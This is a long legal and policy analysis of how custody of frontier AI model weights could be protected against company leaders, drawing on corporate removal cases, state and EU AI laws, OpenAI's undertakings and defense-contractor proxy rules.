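Outside critics raised doubts about the trust well before the offering. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* focused on the stockholders' ability to change the trust without the trustees' consent. It also pointed out the odd fact that the company and some stockholders, not the trustees, could enforce the trust. The charter was mildly reassuring when it became available, but the follow-up post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, concluded that most of the stockholders' power over the trust was probably in the unpublished trust agreement.

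Some of these objections have weakened. The trust has had the right to choose a majority of the board since February 2026. In early 2024, critics could reasonably wonder whether it would ever do so. The danger from outside investors, which Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026) names in its title, also looks smaller for now. Under the terms filed a few months after that paper, public stockholders together have only 49.9% of the general vote.

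The founders are now the greater concern. They hold most of the general vote, run the company and may be able to win over its employees, and they are the people custody is meant to restrain. Mowshowitz adds that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the current trustees' backgrounds give that view some support. A former central banker may be excellent at questioning a board but not know which requests to copy a model should cause alarm.

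Anthropic has been open about the trust's flexibility. In 2023 it called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others. It wanted the trust to be hard to get around, but thought a new institution would probably need correcting. The stockholder supermajority was meant as a "failsafe" in case the trustees behaved badly, and the threshold was to rise as the company gained experience and the stakes grew. In the 2026 filing, the provisions on the future of the special shares have a similar stated purpose, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

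An AI company would need some way to replace trustees who had become corrupt or stopped meeting. Nobody can be sure that five trustees will remain sensible for decades, and a trust that nobody could correct might itself become dangerous. But an angry board can easily mistake trustees who refuse a reckless request for trustees who are behaving badly.

A custody trust can separate those problems better than a trust that elects directors. The example company's document could let a court, or a large majority of independent stockholders, replace trustees who had failed in their duties. Neither group could release the weights directly, and the old copying rules would stay in force until the new trustees and the custodians agreed to change them. Investors could then remove a bad trustee without gaining control of the model.

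## Replacing the custodians while keeping the arrangement

Leaders who cannot change the three-of-five rule can still try to choose the people who apply it. A class vote on amendments doesn't prevent this, because installing three loyal custodians doesn't require amending the charter, contract or trust document.

How easily leaders can replace the custodians depends on who appoints them, who can remove them, on what grounds, and who acts while a removal is in dispute. Leaders who can wait need only the power to appoint. Suppose the example company's board fills every vacancy, and the custodians serve five-year terms, one of which ends each year. The board would have three loyal custodians within two to three years, once three terms had ended. With ten-year terms, one ending every two years, this would take four to six years. If the board can also dismiss custodians whenever it likes, it can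 replace three of them without waiting for their terms to end.

### General Growth's independent managers

General Growth Properties owned or managed more than 200 American shopping centers, and financed many of them through separate subsidiaries. Lenders wanted each subsidiary insulated from trouble elsewhere in the group. Some operating agreements therefore required two independent managers, whose consent the subsidiary needed to file for bankruptcy. Agencies supply such managers for a fee, according to the National Law Review. General Growth's agency supplied at least two managers who served on the boards of more than 150 subsidiaries.

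When General Growth could not refinance its debts during the credit crisis, it replaced the agency's managers on many of these boards with two people it considered better qualified to judge a restructuring. The subsidiaries' boards voted on April 15, 2009, to file for bankruptcy, and 360 companies in the group filed the next day. General Growth told the agency about the dismissals in a letter dated April 16 that gave March 4 as the effective date, so the managers had lost their positions six weeks before they found out. An executive testified that the company had wanted to avoid publicity about its plans and had no contractual duty to tell the managers.

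Several lenders asked the bankruptcy court in New York to dismiss some of the cases as filed in bad faith. Judge Allan Gropper refused in *In re General Growth Properties, Inc.* (2009). He called the firing "admittedly surreptitious", but found that the subsidiaries' documents did not prohibit it and that the new managers met the documents' definition of independence. It was also not an independent manager's job to vote against filing, although the lenders thought it was. The operating agreements required these managers to consider only the subsidiary and its creditors, to the extent the law permitted, but Delaware law required the managers of a solvent company to serve its shareholders. Two of the agency's managers who were still on other subsidiaries' boards had also voted to file.

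The decision does not make every secret replacement acceptable. Gropper was deciding whether to throw out bankruptcy cases, which courts do sparingly, and the lenders conceded, and the dismissed managers agreed, that General Growth had followed its documents. The managers had no apparent expertise in real estate, so the company could plausibly say that it had improved the boards. But an AI company whose custody agreement did not restrict removals could make all the same arguments.

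In *Implications of the ‘Bad Faith Filing’ Decision in GGP’s Bankruptcy Proceeding*, Pinover, Abrams and Klein (2009) expected the ruling to affect how borrowers and lenders structured large real estate loans. Loan documents now commonly let a borrower remove an independent director only for cause, such as willful neglect of duties, and only after notifying the lender, often a few business days ahead. The notice gives the lender time to object, but the borrower still usually picks the replacement. The documents also describe more carefully whose interests the director must consider. A later review by the American Bankruptcy Institute, *Integration and Securitization*, summed up the usual reaction to the case as "bankruptcy-remote is not bankruptcy proof".

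### Conrad Black's bylaws

Conrad Black was chairman and chief executive of Hollinger International, a public newspaper company, and controlled it through a holding company that had most of the votes. In May 2003, according to the Delaware Supreme Court, a large stockholder demanded that the board investigate payments of more than $70 million to Black and others. In January 2004, Black arranged to sell the holding company to the Barclay brothers, two British businessmen. According to Mondaq, they would have gained control of Hollinger International's Telegraph newspapers without having to buy them from the company. The board gave a committee broad powers to respond. The committee included every director except Black, his wife and a close associate.

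Black then had the holding company use its votes to change Hollinger International's bylaws. The amendments dissolved the committee and required unanimous board approval for important decisions, which gave Black a veto. The company sued and won in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Hollinger International v. Black* (2004). The court struck down the amendments because their purpose and effect were inequitable. One reason, according to Delaware Litigation's *Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court in Hollinger Case* (2005), was that they aimed to strip an independent committee of its power. Stockholders may ordinarily amend bylaws, and the court did not find that these amendments violated the corporation statute. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed on April 19, 2005.

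The doctrine comes from *Schnell v. Chris-Craft* (1971). Chris-Craft's directors amended a bylaw and moved the annual stockholder meeting forward to December 8, which left a dissident group too little time to campaign for board seats. Olshan's *Equitable Review in the Delaware Court of Chancery* (2022) recounts the directors' defense that they had complied with the corporation statute. The Delaware Supreme Court invalidated the change anyway, writing that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". According to the opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Problem of Incumbent Control*, management had used "the corporate machinery" to keep itself in office.

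Delaware judges still apply *Schnell*, but challengers often lose. *Chancery Court Declined to Apply Blasius* (2022) discusses *Rosenbaum*, in which a board rejected a rival slate of directors for not complying with a routine advance notice bylaw. Vice Chancellor Slights tested the rejection under *Schnell* and upheld it. The dissidents had submitted their papers just before the deadline and left out important information, and he did not find that the board had manipulated the process.

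Custodians should not rely heavily on this doctrine. It might work against leaders who dismissed three custodians the day after they refused a request, because the timing would be good evidence of motive. It would be much harder to use against leaders who waited for terms to end and then appointed respectable people who agreed with them. The doctrine also enforces duties that directors and controlling stockholders owe to the company and its stockholders. In Black's case, the committee was protecting stockholders from him. Custodians may instead be protecting the public from a use of the model that would make stockholders richer, so leaders could argue that removing the custodians served the stockholders.

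Hollinger International also agreed with the Securities and Exchange Commission to a federal court order providing for a special monitor, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Hollinger Inc. v. Hollinger Intern., Inc*. The monitor would finish a separate committee's investigation of the payments if a change in the board's membership stopped the committee from doing so. Black therefore had less to gain by replacing the directors. A custody agreement could similarly pass a dismissed custodian's vote to an outsider named in advance.

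### Ben & Jerry's independent board

The example company could write much stricter rules on removal than General Growth's lenders had. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's obtained such rules when Unilever bought it in 2000. The merger agreement, filed in court with *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (Cohen, 2022), gave an independent board primary responsibility for the brand's social mission. Under section 6.14(a), Unilever's subsidiary had to remove a director if a majority of the directors in the same class asked it to in writing, and could not "otherwise remove" anyone. The independent directors, called Class I directors, designated candidates for their own seats. Unilever's chief counsel at the time later said that Unilever could not "run out the clock."

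The arrangement went two decades without a serious conflict. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded in June 2022 by announcing the sale of the Israeli business to a local licensee who would keep selling there. The independent board sued, but on August 22 Judge Andrew Carter refused a preliminary injunction because Ben & Jerry's had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm, Just Food reported. The parties settled later that year. In November 2024, the board sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement and censoring statements about Gaza, according to Fortune (2024) and later court filings.

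Unilever spun off its ice cream business as Magnum in December 2025. Within days, Magnum adopted new eligibility rules for Ben & Jerry's independent board, including a nine-year term limit that counted years already served. It removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, as unfit to serve, and told two other directors to leave by the end of the year. The rest had to complete training, Reuters reported. By late January 2026, six of the eight board members had gone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Only the chief executive and a director appointed by Unilever remained.

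Magnum argued that it had lawfully amended the bylaws and that the directors no longer qualified. The former directors and the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, replied in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that disqualifying a director amounts to removing them, that the merger agreement contained no term limit, and that a bylaw cannot cancel a promise in a contract. They say Magnum also changed the quorum rules so that the board could meet without any independent directors, and used the new bylaws to reject a nominee whom its own chief executive had just welcomed. They also allege that in February 2024, the executive who now runs Magnum told the head of Ben & Jerry's to "fix your board" and threatened to get rid of its members.

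Magnum, however, accused Mittal of serious misconduct and cited an Ernst & Young audit that had raised concerns about conflicts of interest at the foundation, according to VCPost's *Ben & Jerry's Board Reduced to Two Directors After Magnum's Misconduct Allegations* (2026). In September 2026, Magnum called her conduct "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). The plaintiffs maintain in their brief that the audit found no wrongdoing and that Unilever has refused to hand over the report. Mittal has sued the companies for defamation.

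On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. According to Stempel's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*, Castel held that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They could still challenge the new eligibility rules, and the claims over missed payments survived. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes the judge as acknowledging that the board's authority was "in tension with" the limits on its power to sue.

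Five days later, before any ruling on whether the eligibility rules were valid, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors. Co-founder Ben Cohen argued that the company had added them improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The new directors have backgrounds in social justice, civil rights and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*), and they may prove excellent. But even if the former directors eventually win, the former directors will have been off the board for at least most of a year while others used its powers.

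### Why the outcomes differed

| | General Growth | Hollinger | Ben & Jerry's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the independent people? | The parent | The board chose the committee | The independent directors designated candidates, whom the parent had to elect |
| Who could remove them? | The parent | The controlling stockholder, by changing the bylaws | The parent, if a majority of their class asked |
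| On what grounds? | Any | Any that a court did not find inequitable | The contract listed none, and the parent later added eligibility rules |
| Who acted during the dispute? | The replacements | The existing board | The chief executive and the parent's appointee, then three new directors |

The wording of the documents only partly explains these outcomes. Ben & Jerry's had the strictest rule on removal, but its directors have not yet regained their seats. Hollinger's committee won even though no rule prohibited dissolving it.

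Hollinger's independent directors were still in office, so they could have the company sue in its own name and at its own expense. They were also asking a judge to leave things as they were. The Ben & Jerry's directors had lost their seats and could sue only for themselves. General Growth's managers didn't sue at all. By the time anyone objected on the lenders' behalf, hundreds of companies were in bankruptcy, and ruling for the lenders would have required the judge to undo some of those filings.

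Motive mattered too. Black was trying to push through a sale that benefited him at the other stockholders' expense, while General Growth convinced the judge that it was preserving value for everyone. Custodians cannot count on a judge's view of motive, so they need a contract or charter that both restricts removal and keeps them in their posts until the dispute is resolved.

### Four removal clauses for the example company

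Suppose the leadership wants to copy the weights to a server that it alone controls. Two of the five custodians, Ann and Bob, will approve, but Carol, Dev and Eve refuse. The board can fill vacancies, so it needs to replace only one of the three.

If the company's leadership can remove custodians at will, it can dismiss Carol, appoint a friend in her place and have three approvals the same day, all without breaking the agreement. A 30-day notice period would give Carol time to warn people, but it wouldn't prevent her removal.

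The strength of a clause that allows removal only for cause depends on who decides whether there is cause. If the board decides, it can accuse Carol of leaking confidential information and replace her the same day. She might win her lawsuit a year later, long after her replacement had approved the copy. The definition of cause should state that refusing a request is never cause by itself. Given what happened at Ben & Jerry's, the clause should also cover anything that has the same effect as removal, such as a new term limit, a training requirement, a cut in pay or the abolition of a seat. New qualifications should apply only to custodians appointed later.

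The agreement could instead require the other custodians' consent. If three of Carol's four colleagues must agree, Ann and Bob need Dev or Eve to join them. This gives the leadership no easier route than before, since either of those two could approve the copy instead. However, the clause must name a fixed number. The Ben & Jerry's agreement used a majority of the directors then in office. Under a rule like that, if Dev and Eve resigned and the board left their seats empty, Ann and Bob would be Carol's only colleagues and could expel her.

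Under the strongest of the four clauses, a removal takes effect only after a court confirms the cause. Carol keeps her vote and her key while the board tries to prove its case, so the leadership gains nothing from a false accusation. But a custodian who really has sold her vote also stays in place, perhaps for many months.

The three-of-five rule makes that drawback easy to reduce. To protect the weights from a corrupt custodian, the agreement can let the board suspend Carol immediately, as long as nobody takes her place and the company still needs three approvals. Suspending her then has the same effect as her refusing every request. Even if the board suspended Carol, Dev and Eve together, it would have only Ann's and Bob's approvals, which are too few to unlock the weights.

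Replacing custodians preserves the arrangement only if the board does not choose the replacements. An independent foundation could fill vacancies, and a custodian whose term had ended could stay until her successor took over, so that the leadership would gain nothing by delaying the replacement. The escrow holder and the approval software should accept a new custodian's key only with the foundation's signature. Otherwise, an executive could bypass the procedure by having an engineer update the list of valid keys.

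These terms belong in both the contract and the charter, and any change to them should require the custody share's vote. Bylaws are too easy to amend, as both Black and Magnum showed. The custodians also should not be directors, because Delaware law lets a majority of the stockholders remove directors without cause unless the board has staggered terms or another exception applies.

### Custodians who fail or are captured

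Strong protection from removal can also protect people who should not be custodians. General Growth's original managers held so many posts that they could hardly have known much about each one. If Magnum's accusations are true, it had good reason to want a new chair. A custodian might become too ill to work, stop reading requests, or take orders from a foreign government. Three custodians acting together could decide what happens to the company's most powerful model, and they might be no more trustworthy than the executives they restrain.

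The three-of-five rule gives some protection because it still works with two bad custodians. Fixed terms limit how long a bad appointment lasts, but they should not be renewable, or custodians may try to please whoever can renew them. The agreement could also require technical knowledge and limit how many similar posts a custodian may hold, which would exclude people like General Growth's managers.

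The harder case is when all three custodians refuse every request out of stubbornness or neglect. The company can then ask a court to remove them. A judge may struggle to decide whether a particular use of a model is safe, but can more easily tell whether a custodian reads the requests and gives reasons. Cause for removal should therefore include persistent failure to consider requests. It should not include missed deadlines when the company has sent more requests than anyone could review. Otherwise, the leadership could send 200 in a week and accuse the custodians of neglect.

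If the three are loyal to the leadership, the company will not ask anyone to remove them. The foundation therefore needs its own right to suspend custodians and start a removal case. Since it also fills vacancies, it should not be able to complete a removal alone, or whoever gained control of the foundation could replace all five custodians. A court would then have to decide, but it can rule only on cases that someone brings. Legislators could require a regulator's approval before anyone replaced a custodian, but a company cannot create that check by contract.

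## Custody as a duty imposed by government

If a statute required the example company to keep its weights under shared control, the company would break the law by copying them without the custodians, even if all five custodians, the foundation and every stockholder had agreed to end custody. A merger or a move to another state would not end the duty if the statute also covered the new company. Bankruptcy would also be less likely to release the company than if the duty came only from a private agreement, because a bankrupt company generally has to keep obeying safety laws.

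If the government imposed the custody duty, officials would have the power to release the company from it. A legislature can repeal the statute, a regulator can grant an exemption, and an attorney general can decline to bring a case. Courts rarely order officials to enforce a law. A public duty therefore works best against leaders who act in secret or without political support, and worst against leaders whose company the government needs.

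### What California and New York require

Two states have laws on securing weights, and neither requires outside custodians. California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and took effect at the start of 2026. Its sponsor's State Senate office presented it as a way to codify companies' voluntary commitments. The law requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan called a frontier AI framework. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the plan must cover how the company protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

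New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the Act requires the same framework as California's law. Both laws require frameworks only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Models trained with less computing power are exempt, however capable they are.

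The word "internal" is encouraging because it means the framework has to deal with insiders. But "unauthorized" leaves the same gap for chief executives as METR's description of company policies does. The example company could close it with one sentence in its framework, stating that nobody is authorized to copy the weights or use them for a new purpose unless three of the five custodians approve. A copy that the chief executive ordered alone would then violate the framework. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

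The term "unreleased" is less clear. The weights of a closed model stay secret after customers start using it, so they probably still count as unreleased, but a company could argue that the clause stops applying at launch.

Leaders could also rewrite the framework. California developers must update theirs at least once a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and both states let a company make material changes without permission if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The chief executive could delete the custody rule on June 1, copy the weights on June 2 in compliance with the new framework, and publish the change on July 1. The justification might embarrass the company, but no official has to accept it.

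The penalties for breaking the framework would also be small for a company of this size. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and California can seek up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, New York's maximum penalty for a first violation would be 0.2% of the $500 million the leadership expected to gain. The New York law's section on violations does not mention an order to return or delete a copy, although the law leaves the state's other legal powers intact.

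New York's reporting rules probably don't cover a secret copy of a model's weights. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but unauthorized access to weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. Two other provisions may be more useful. Large developers must send a new state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must also file a disclosure statement and renew it whenever ownership of a frontier model changes, so the state should get some notice if the weights move to a subsidiary or a trust. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

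The new office can write rules to carry out the law and consider additional reporting requirements. It could probably require companies to report changes to a custody arrangement. A rule requiring them to appoint custodians would go well beyond the powers the law describes.

### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries such risk. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, three times the gain in the example.

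A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security covers insiders as well as outside attackers, with measures such as background checks and limits on who can access unreleased weights. Companies that sign the code write their own frameworks and can revise them, but they must send each new version to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. The AI Office can then object that the new version is inadequate under the Act. The two state laws do not give officials a comparable standard.

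Neither the Act nor the code requires a custodian from outside the company. The Commission could decide that security is inadequate if a chief executive acting alone can copy the weights, but the text does not require that interpretation. The Act governs models that companies place on the European market, so an American company could argue that a model it ran only on its own machines in the United States was outside the Commission's authority.

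| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty concerning weights | Publish and follow a plan for securing them | Publish and follow a plan for securing them | Keep them adequately secure |
| Can the company rewrite its plan? | Yes, with publication and a justification | Yes, with publication and a justification | Yes, but the plan must still meet the Act's standard |
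| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office overseeing the law | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Outside custodians required? | No | No | No |

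The state duties could disappear without any decision by the company. The law firm Jones Walker notes that Hochul first signed the RAISE Act only days after President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override state laws. In mid-2026, Pozza and colleagues described the RAISE Act as in tension with the federal push for a single national AI law. If Congress passed a weaker national rule that displaced the state laws, a company could drop custody from its framework without having to explain the change to the states.

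### When a broken promise is deception

A company that advertises custody to its customers, even though no law requires it, is still subject to Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids deceptive commercial practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and is important to their choices, such as whether to buy. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. In 2020, it accused the video-meeting company Zoom of promising end-to-end encryption, under which only the participants can read a conversation, while keeping keys that could unlock customers' meetings. Zoom settled the case. An AI company that advertised outside custody while its executives held a full set of keys would be in a similar position.

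The FTC's case would depend heavily on when the company disclosed the change. Suppose the example company's website tells customers that nobody can copy the model without three outside custodians. If the leadership secretly ends custody and leaves the page up, the claim becomes false and the FTC has a good case. If the leadership announces the change first and updates the page, both the old and new statements are true while they are posted. The FTC might argue that customers had signed long contracts because of the promise, but this would be harder to prove. It would be harder still if the company had warned that the policy was "subject to change", as Anthropic does with its roadmap goals.

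The FTC would also have to show that customers cared about who can copy the weights. A hospital choosing a model might care a lot about its patients' records but hardly at all about access to the weights.

After a first offense, the FTC typically obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, that bars further deception, and it can seek large fines if the company violates the order. Deception law therefore discourages leaders from lying about custody but doesn't stop them from ending it openly. New York's law also forbids materially false statements about compliance with a framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

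### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

OpenAI's 2025 promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware are harder to drop, because the attorneys general negotiated them and can go to court to enforce them. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI began as one, so it needed both offices to let its restructuring proceed.

The terms require directors to consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, and they let the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoint and remove the company's directors. They also preserve the foundation's safety and security committee, which can require safeguards and halt the release of a model. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though the chair may observe the company's board meetings. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to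 its governance. This duty gives them time to object, negotiate or sue, but it doesn't require OpenAI to get their consent.

These terms do not put the weights under outside control. The committee can halt a release, but an executive copying the weights to a private server would not count as one. The committee also holds no keys, so it depends on OpenAI's staff to carry out its decisions. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 did not add outside custodians.

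The attorneys general could have asked for custody as part of the deal, and they had leverage because OpenAI badly wanted their approval. Few other companies will give officials the same opportunity. Anthropic, for example, did not start as a charity, so it had no conversion for them to approve. A successor might also agree to relax the terms, since both states elect their attorneys general.

### Proxy holders at defense contractors

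The US government already makes some owners hand control of their companies to outsiders. A defense contractor needs a clearance to work with classified information, and it generally cannot keep one while a foreign owner has unchecked power over it. The rule is section 117.11 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government publishes online at eCFR. If the foreign stake is too small to elect a director, a board resolution may be enough. If the foreign owner controls the company, the government can accept a proxy agreement. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, a guide from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, and the regulation describe how one works:

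1. The foreign owner keeps its shares but gives the votes to three proxy holders, whom the government must approve.
2. The proxy holders must be US citizens living in the United States and must qualify for security clearances. New ones cannot have had any previous involvement with the contractor, its affiliates or the owner.
3. All three join the board, and only they can elect its other members.
4. They run the company independently of the owner. The agreement may require the owner's approval for a few major steps, such as a merger, a bankruptcy filing or the sale of a substantial part of the assets.
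5. The proxy holders and officers with clearances form a security committee. Management selects the company's security officer, but the committee's chair must agree to any appointment or replacement.
6. The chair reports to the government each year on compliance, including any breaches and any changes in key managers, with the reasons. Officials also meet the committee at least once a year.

The regulation has no rule on when the owner may remove a proxy holder, so the individual agreement sets the terms, typically allowing removal only for serious misconduct and with the government's consent. Removing a proxy holder would gain the owner little, because the replacement would also need the government's approval and could not have earlier ties to the owner. General Growth, by contrast, could dismiss its independent managers in secret and choose their successors.

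A contractor that refuses to adopt these protections loses its clearance. The parallel rule for government agencies, eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, also requires every agreement to include remedies the government can use if the company does not comply. Losing a clearance could ruin a company that depends on classified work. An AI company that sells mostly to the public could give up that work and keep its weights under the chief executive's control.

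In exceptional cases, the government can also grant a limited clearance to a company with none of these protections because an agency needs its work. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5220.32, Volume 2* (2014), a manual for officials, a senior official sponsoring such a clearance may have to certify in writing that the agency accepts the risk. This records who waived the rule and why, but does not prevent the waiver. The ordinary arrangements have not always worked well either. GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, examined weaknesses in proxy agreements and related arrangements.

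Still, the government has found the approach useful enough to propose extending it. In May 2026, the Defense Department proposed applying the foreign-ownership rules to unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million, which would affect an estimated 37,740 entities, according to Thompson Hine's *Expanding the Net* (2026). The government could similarly require custody from AI companies that want its contracts, although even the 2026 proposal carries out a law that Congress had already passed.

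### What a similar rule for weights would need

A custody statute should copy only some of the proxy rules. Proxy holders run the whole company, whereas custodians need only the power to refuse. The proxy rules also rely on the contractor's American executives, and executives are among the people custody is meant to restrain. But the rules on independence, government approval, annual reports and the security officer would suit custodians. Under an equivalent of the security officer rule, the company would need the custodians' agreement to replace the engineer in charge of the approval system, so an executive could not simply install someone more obedient.

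Like a careful contract or charter clause, the statute would have to cover backups, copies at subsidiaries, models made from the original, and successors.

A custody duty would need a stronger sanction than the loss of government contracts. The most direct option is to require a license to run a covered model. But a regulator might hesitate to revoke the license over one forbidden copy of the weights, because that would shut down a service that millions of people use. The regulator should therefore also be able to suspend new uses of the model and impose fines large enough to outweigh the gain from a violation, as the EU's fines might be.

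The harder problem is keeping the government from abusing the arrangement. Davidson thought a coup led by a head of state had much more precedent than one led by a company. If a president could choose all five custodians through a loyal regulator, the statute would give the president a way to obtain the strongest model. The regulator should be able to reject an unsuitable candidate or an improper removal, but not to choose the custodians or unlock the weights. An independent foundation could keep making the appointments.

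Waivers need similar limits. The law could require an official who wants to excuse the company from custody to give written reasons, notify the custodians and a committee of Congress, and wait 30 days. An emergency exception might be unavoidable, but it should permit only a particular, logged use of the model, never an unrestricted copy. Congress could still repeal all of this, though repeal would require a public vote.

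### Constitutional objections

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) analyzed the legal risks of licenses for releasing AI models and of secrecy rules for AI research. Much of their analysis also applies to custody.

Mark and Scher's most important conclusion for custody is that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights as speech. Engineers discuss training algorithms, but nobody communicates ideas by listing billions of parameters. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which a federal appeals court declined to treat as protected expression in a dispute over encryption software. That opinion does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether software is speech. A company could reply that a language model's whole function is to produce language, so its technical parts cannot be separated from its expressive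 ones.

Custody is easier to defend against a First Amendment objection than a licensing scheme for releases, because it mainly restricts who can copy and run the weights inside a company. The objection would be stronger if custodians used a legal power to block a new chatbot because they disliked what it might write. Mark and Scher think courts would probably uphold a licensing scheme even if the First Amendment applied, as long as the scheme had clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and required the government to justify each refusal. A custody statute should meet those conditions too. A contract can let custodians refuse any request they think is unsafe, but custodians whose power comes from a statute may need written criteria and a deadline.

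A federal agency could not impose custody on its own initiative. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher found that no existing agency had such authority over advanced AI models. They judged the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for an AI order in 2023, to be a risky basis because its purpose is to secure supplies for national defense, not to restrict a technology.

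Even after Congress acted, the agency would be slow to issue rules. White House review of a major proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule can take 90 more. These steps can take up to 240 days in total, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Approval to collect information from companies can take more than 200 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process. For custody, it would be simpler to put the main duty in the statute itself, so that it would bind companies before the agency finished the technical details.

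The company would also have a right to fair procedure, so the government would ordinarily have to give it notice and a hearing before revoking a license. Courts have allowed officials to act before a hearing in emergencies, for instance to seize diseased food, and Mark and Scher expect them to allow the same for a dangerous model. They advise lawmakers to define exactly when a developer's legal entitlement begins and to let licenses expire unless renewed. If a custody duty applied before training began, the company would have little basis for claiming that it had expected to control the finished model alone.

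Equal protection is a smaller concern. A company could argue that lawmakers had singled it out, especially if only one developer had a model powerful enough to fall under the statute. That argument should fail if the statute sets a general threshold that any rival could later cross, because the government would need only a rational reason for treating the company differently.

Mark and Scher left aside the Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property for this purpose, so the clause probably covers weights. A custody statute would let the company keep owning the model and earning money from it, so a claim for compensation would be difficult but not hopeless. The claim would be strongest if the law forced the company to give outsiders a usable copy, and much weaker if each custodian held only part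 of a key. If the custodians' refusals made the model nearly worthless, a court might order the government to pay even if the statute were otherwise valid.

A court might also object to private custodians exercising a power that Congress had created. Judges are more likely to accept this when a public agency supervises the private body, so the regulator would probably need some authority to review the custodians' refusals. But if the regulator could order them to unlock the weights, the government could use the model over their objections. A safer design would let the regulator send a refusal back to the custodians with reasons, but allow only a judge to order the release of the weights.

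## Who could sue, and how they would find out

A custody rule restrains the leadership only if someone learns of a breach and has standing to sue over it. Suppose the example company's chief executive has an engineer copy the weights to a private server without asking the custodians. The company has signed its custody agreement with the five custodians and an independent foundation, which holds the custody share.

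| Possible plaintiff | Right they hold | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Serving custodian | The company's promise in the custody agreement | The company may argue that the promise was never valid |
| Removed custodian | The same agreement, including its removal rules | The company may argue that her rights ended with her post |
| Stockholder | A chance to bring the company's own claim for it | The board normally controls that claim |
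| Trustee | Ownership of whatever the trust holds | The trustee may have agreed to the copy |
| Attorney general | The state's power to protect charitable property | The company is not a charity |
| Employee | Employment and whistleblower law | These laws protect a job, not the custody rule |
| Member of the public | Usually none | The company promised this person nothing |

The serving custodian has the simplest claim because she signed the agreement. If only the charter mentioned her, she might have no claim, since a charter binds the company and its stockholders and she owns no stock. The foundation has the strongest position because it is both a party to the agreement and a stockholder.

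The former directors of Ben & Jerry's can challenge the rules that disqualified them but cannot sue on the company's behalf. A removed custodian could be in a similar position, able to contest her dismissal but not a copy of the weights that her replacement approved. The agreement should therefore let her enforce all its terms until a court upholds her removal.

If trustees who own the weights give in to the leadership, somebody has to sue the trustees. At Anthropic, the original terms gave the company and some long-standing stockholders the right to sue.

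### Stockholders and the 2% rule

If the company does not sue an executive who takes the weights, a stockholder can try to sue on its behalf in a derivative suit. In Delaware, the stockholder must have owned stock when the wrong occurred, and must either ask the board to sue or show that at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially. If the chief executive acted alone, a judge will usually leave the decision to the board, which might prefer to settle the matter quietly.

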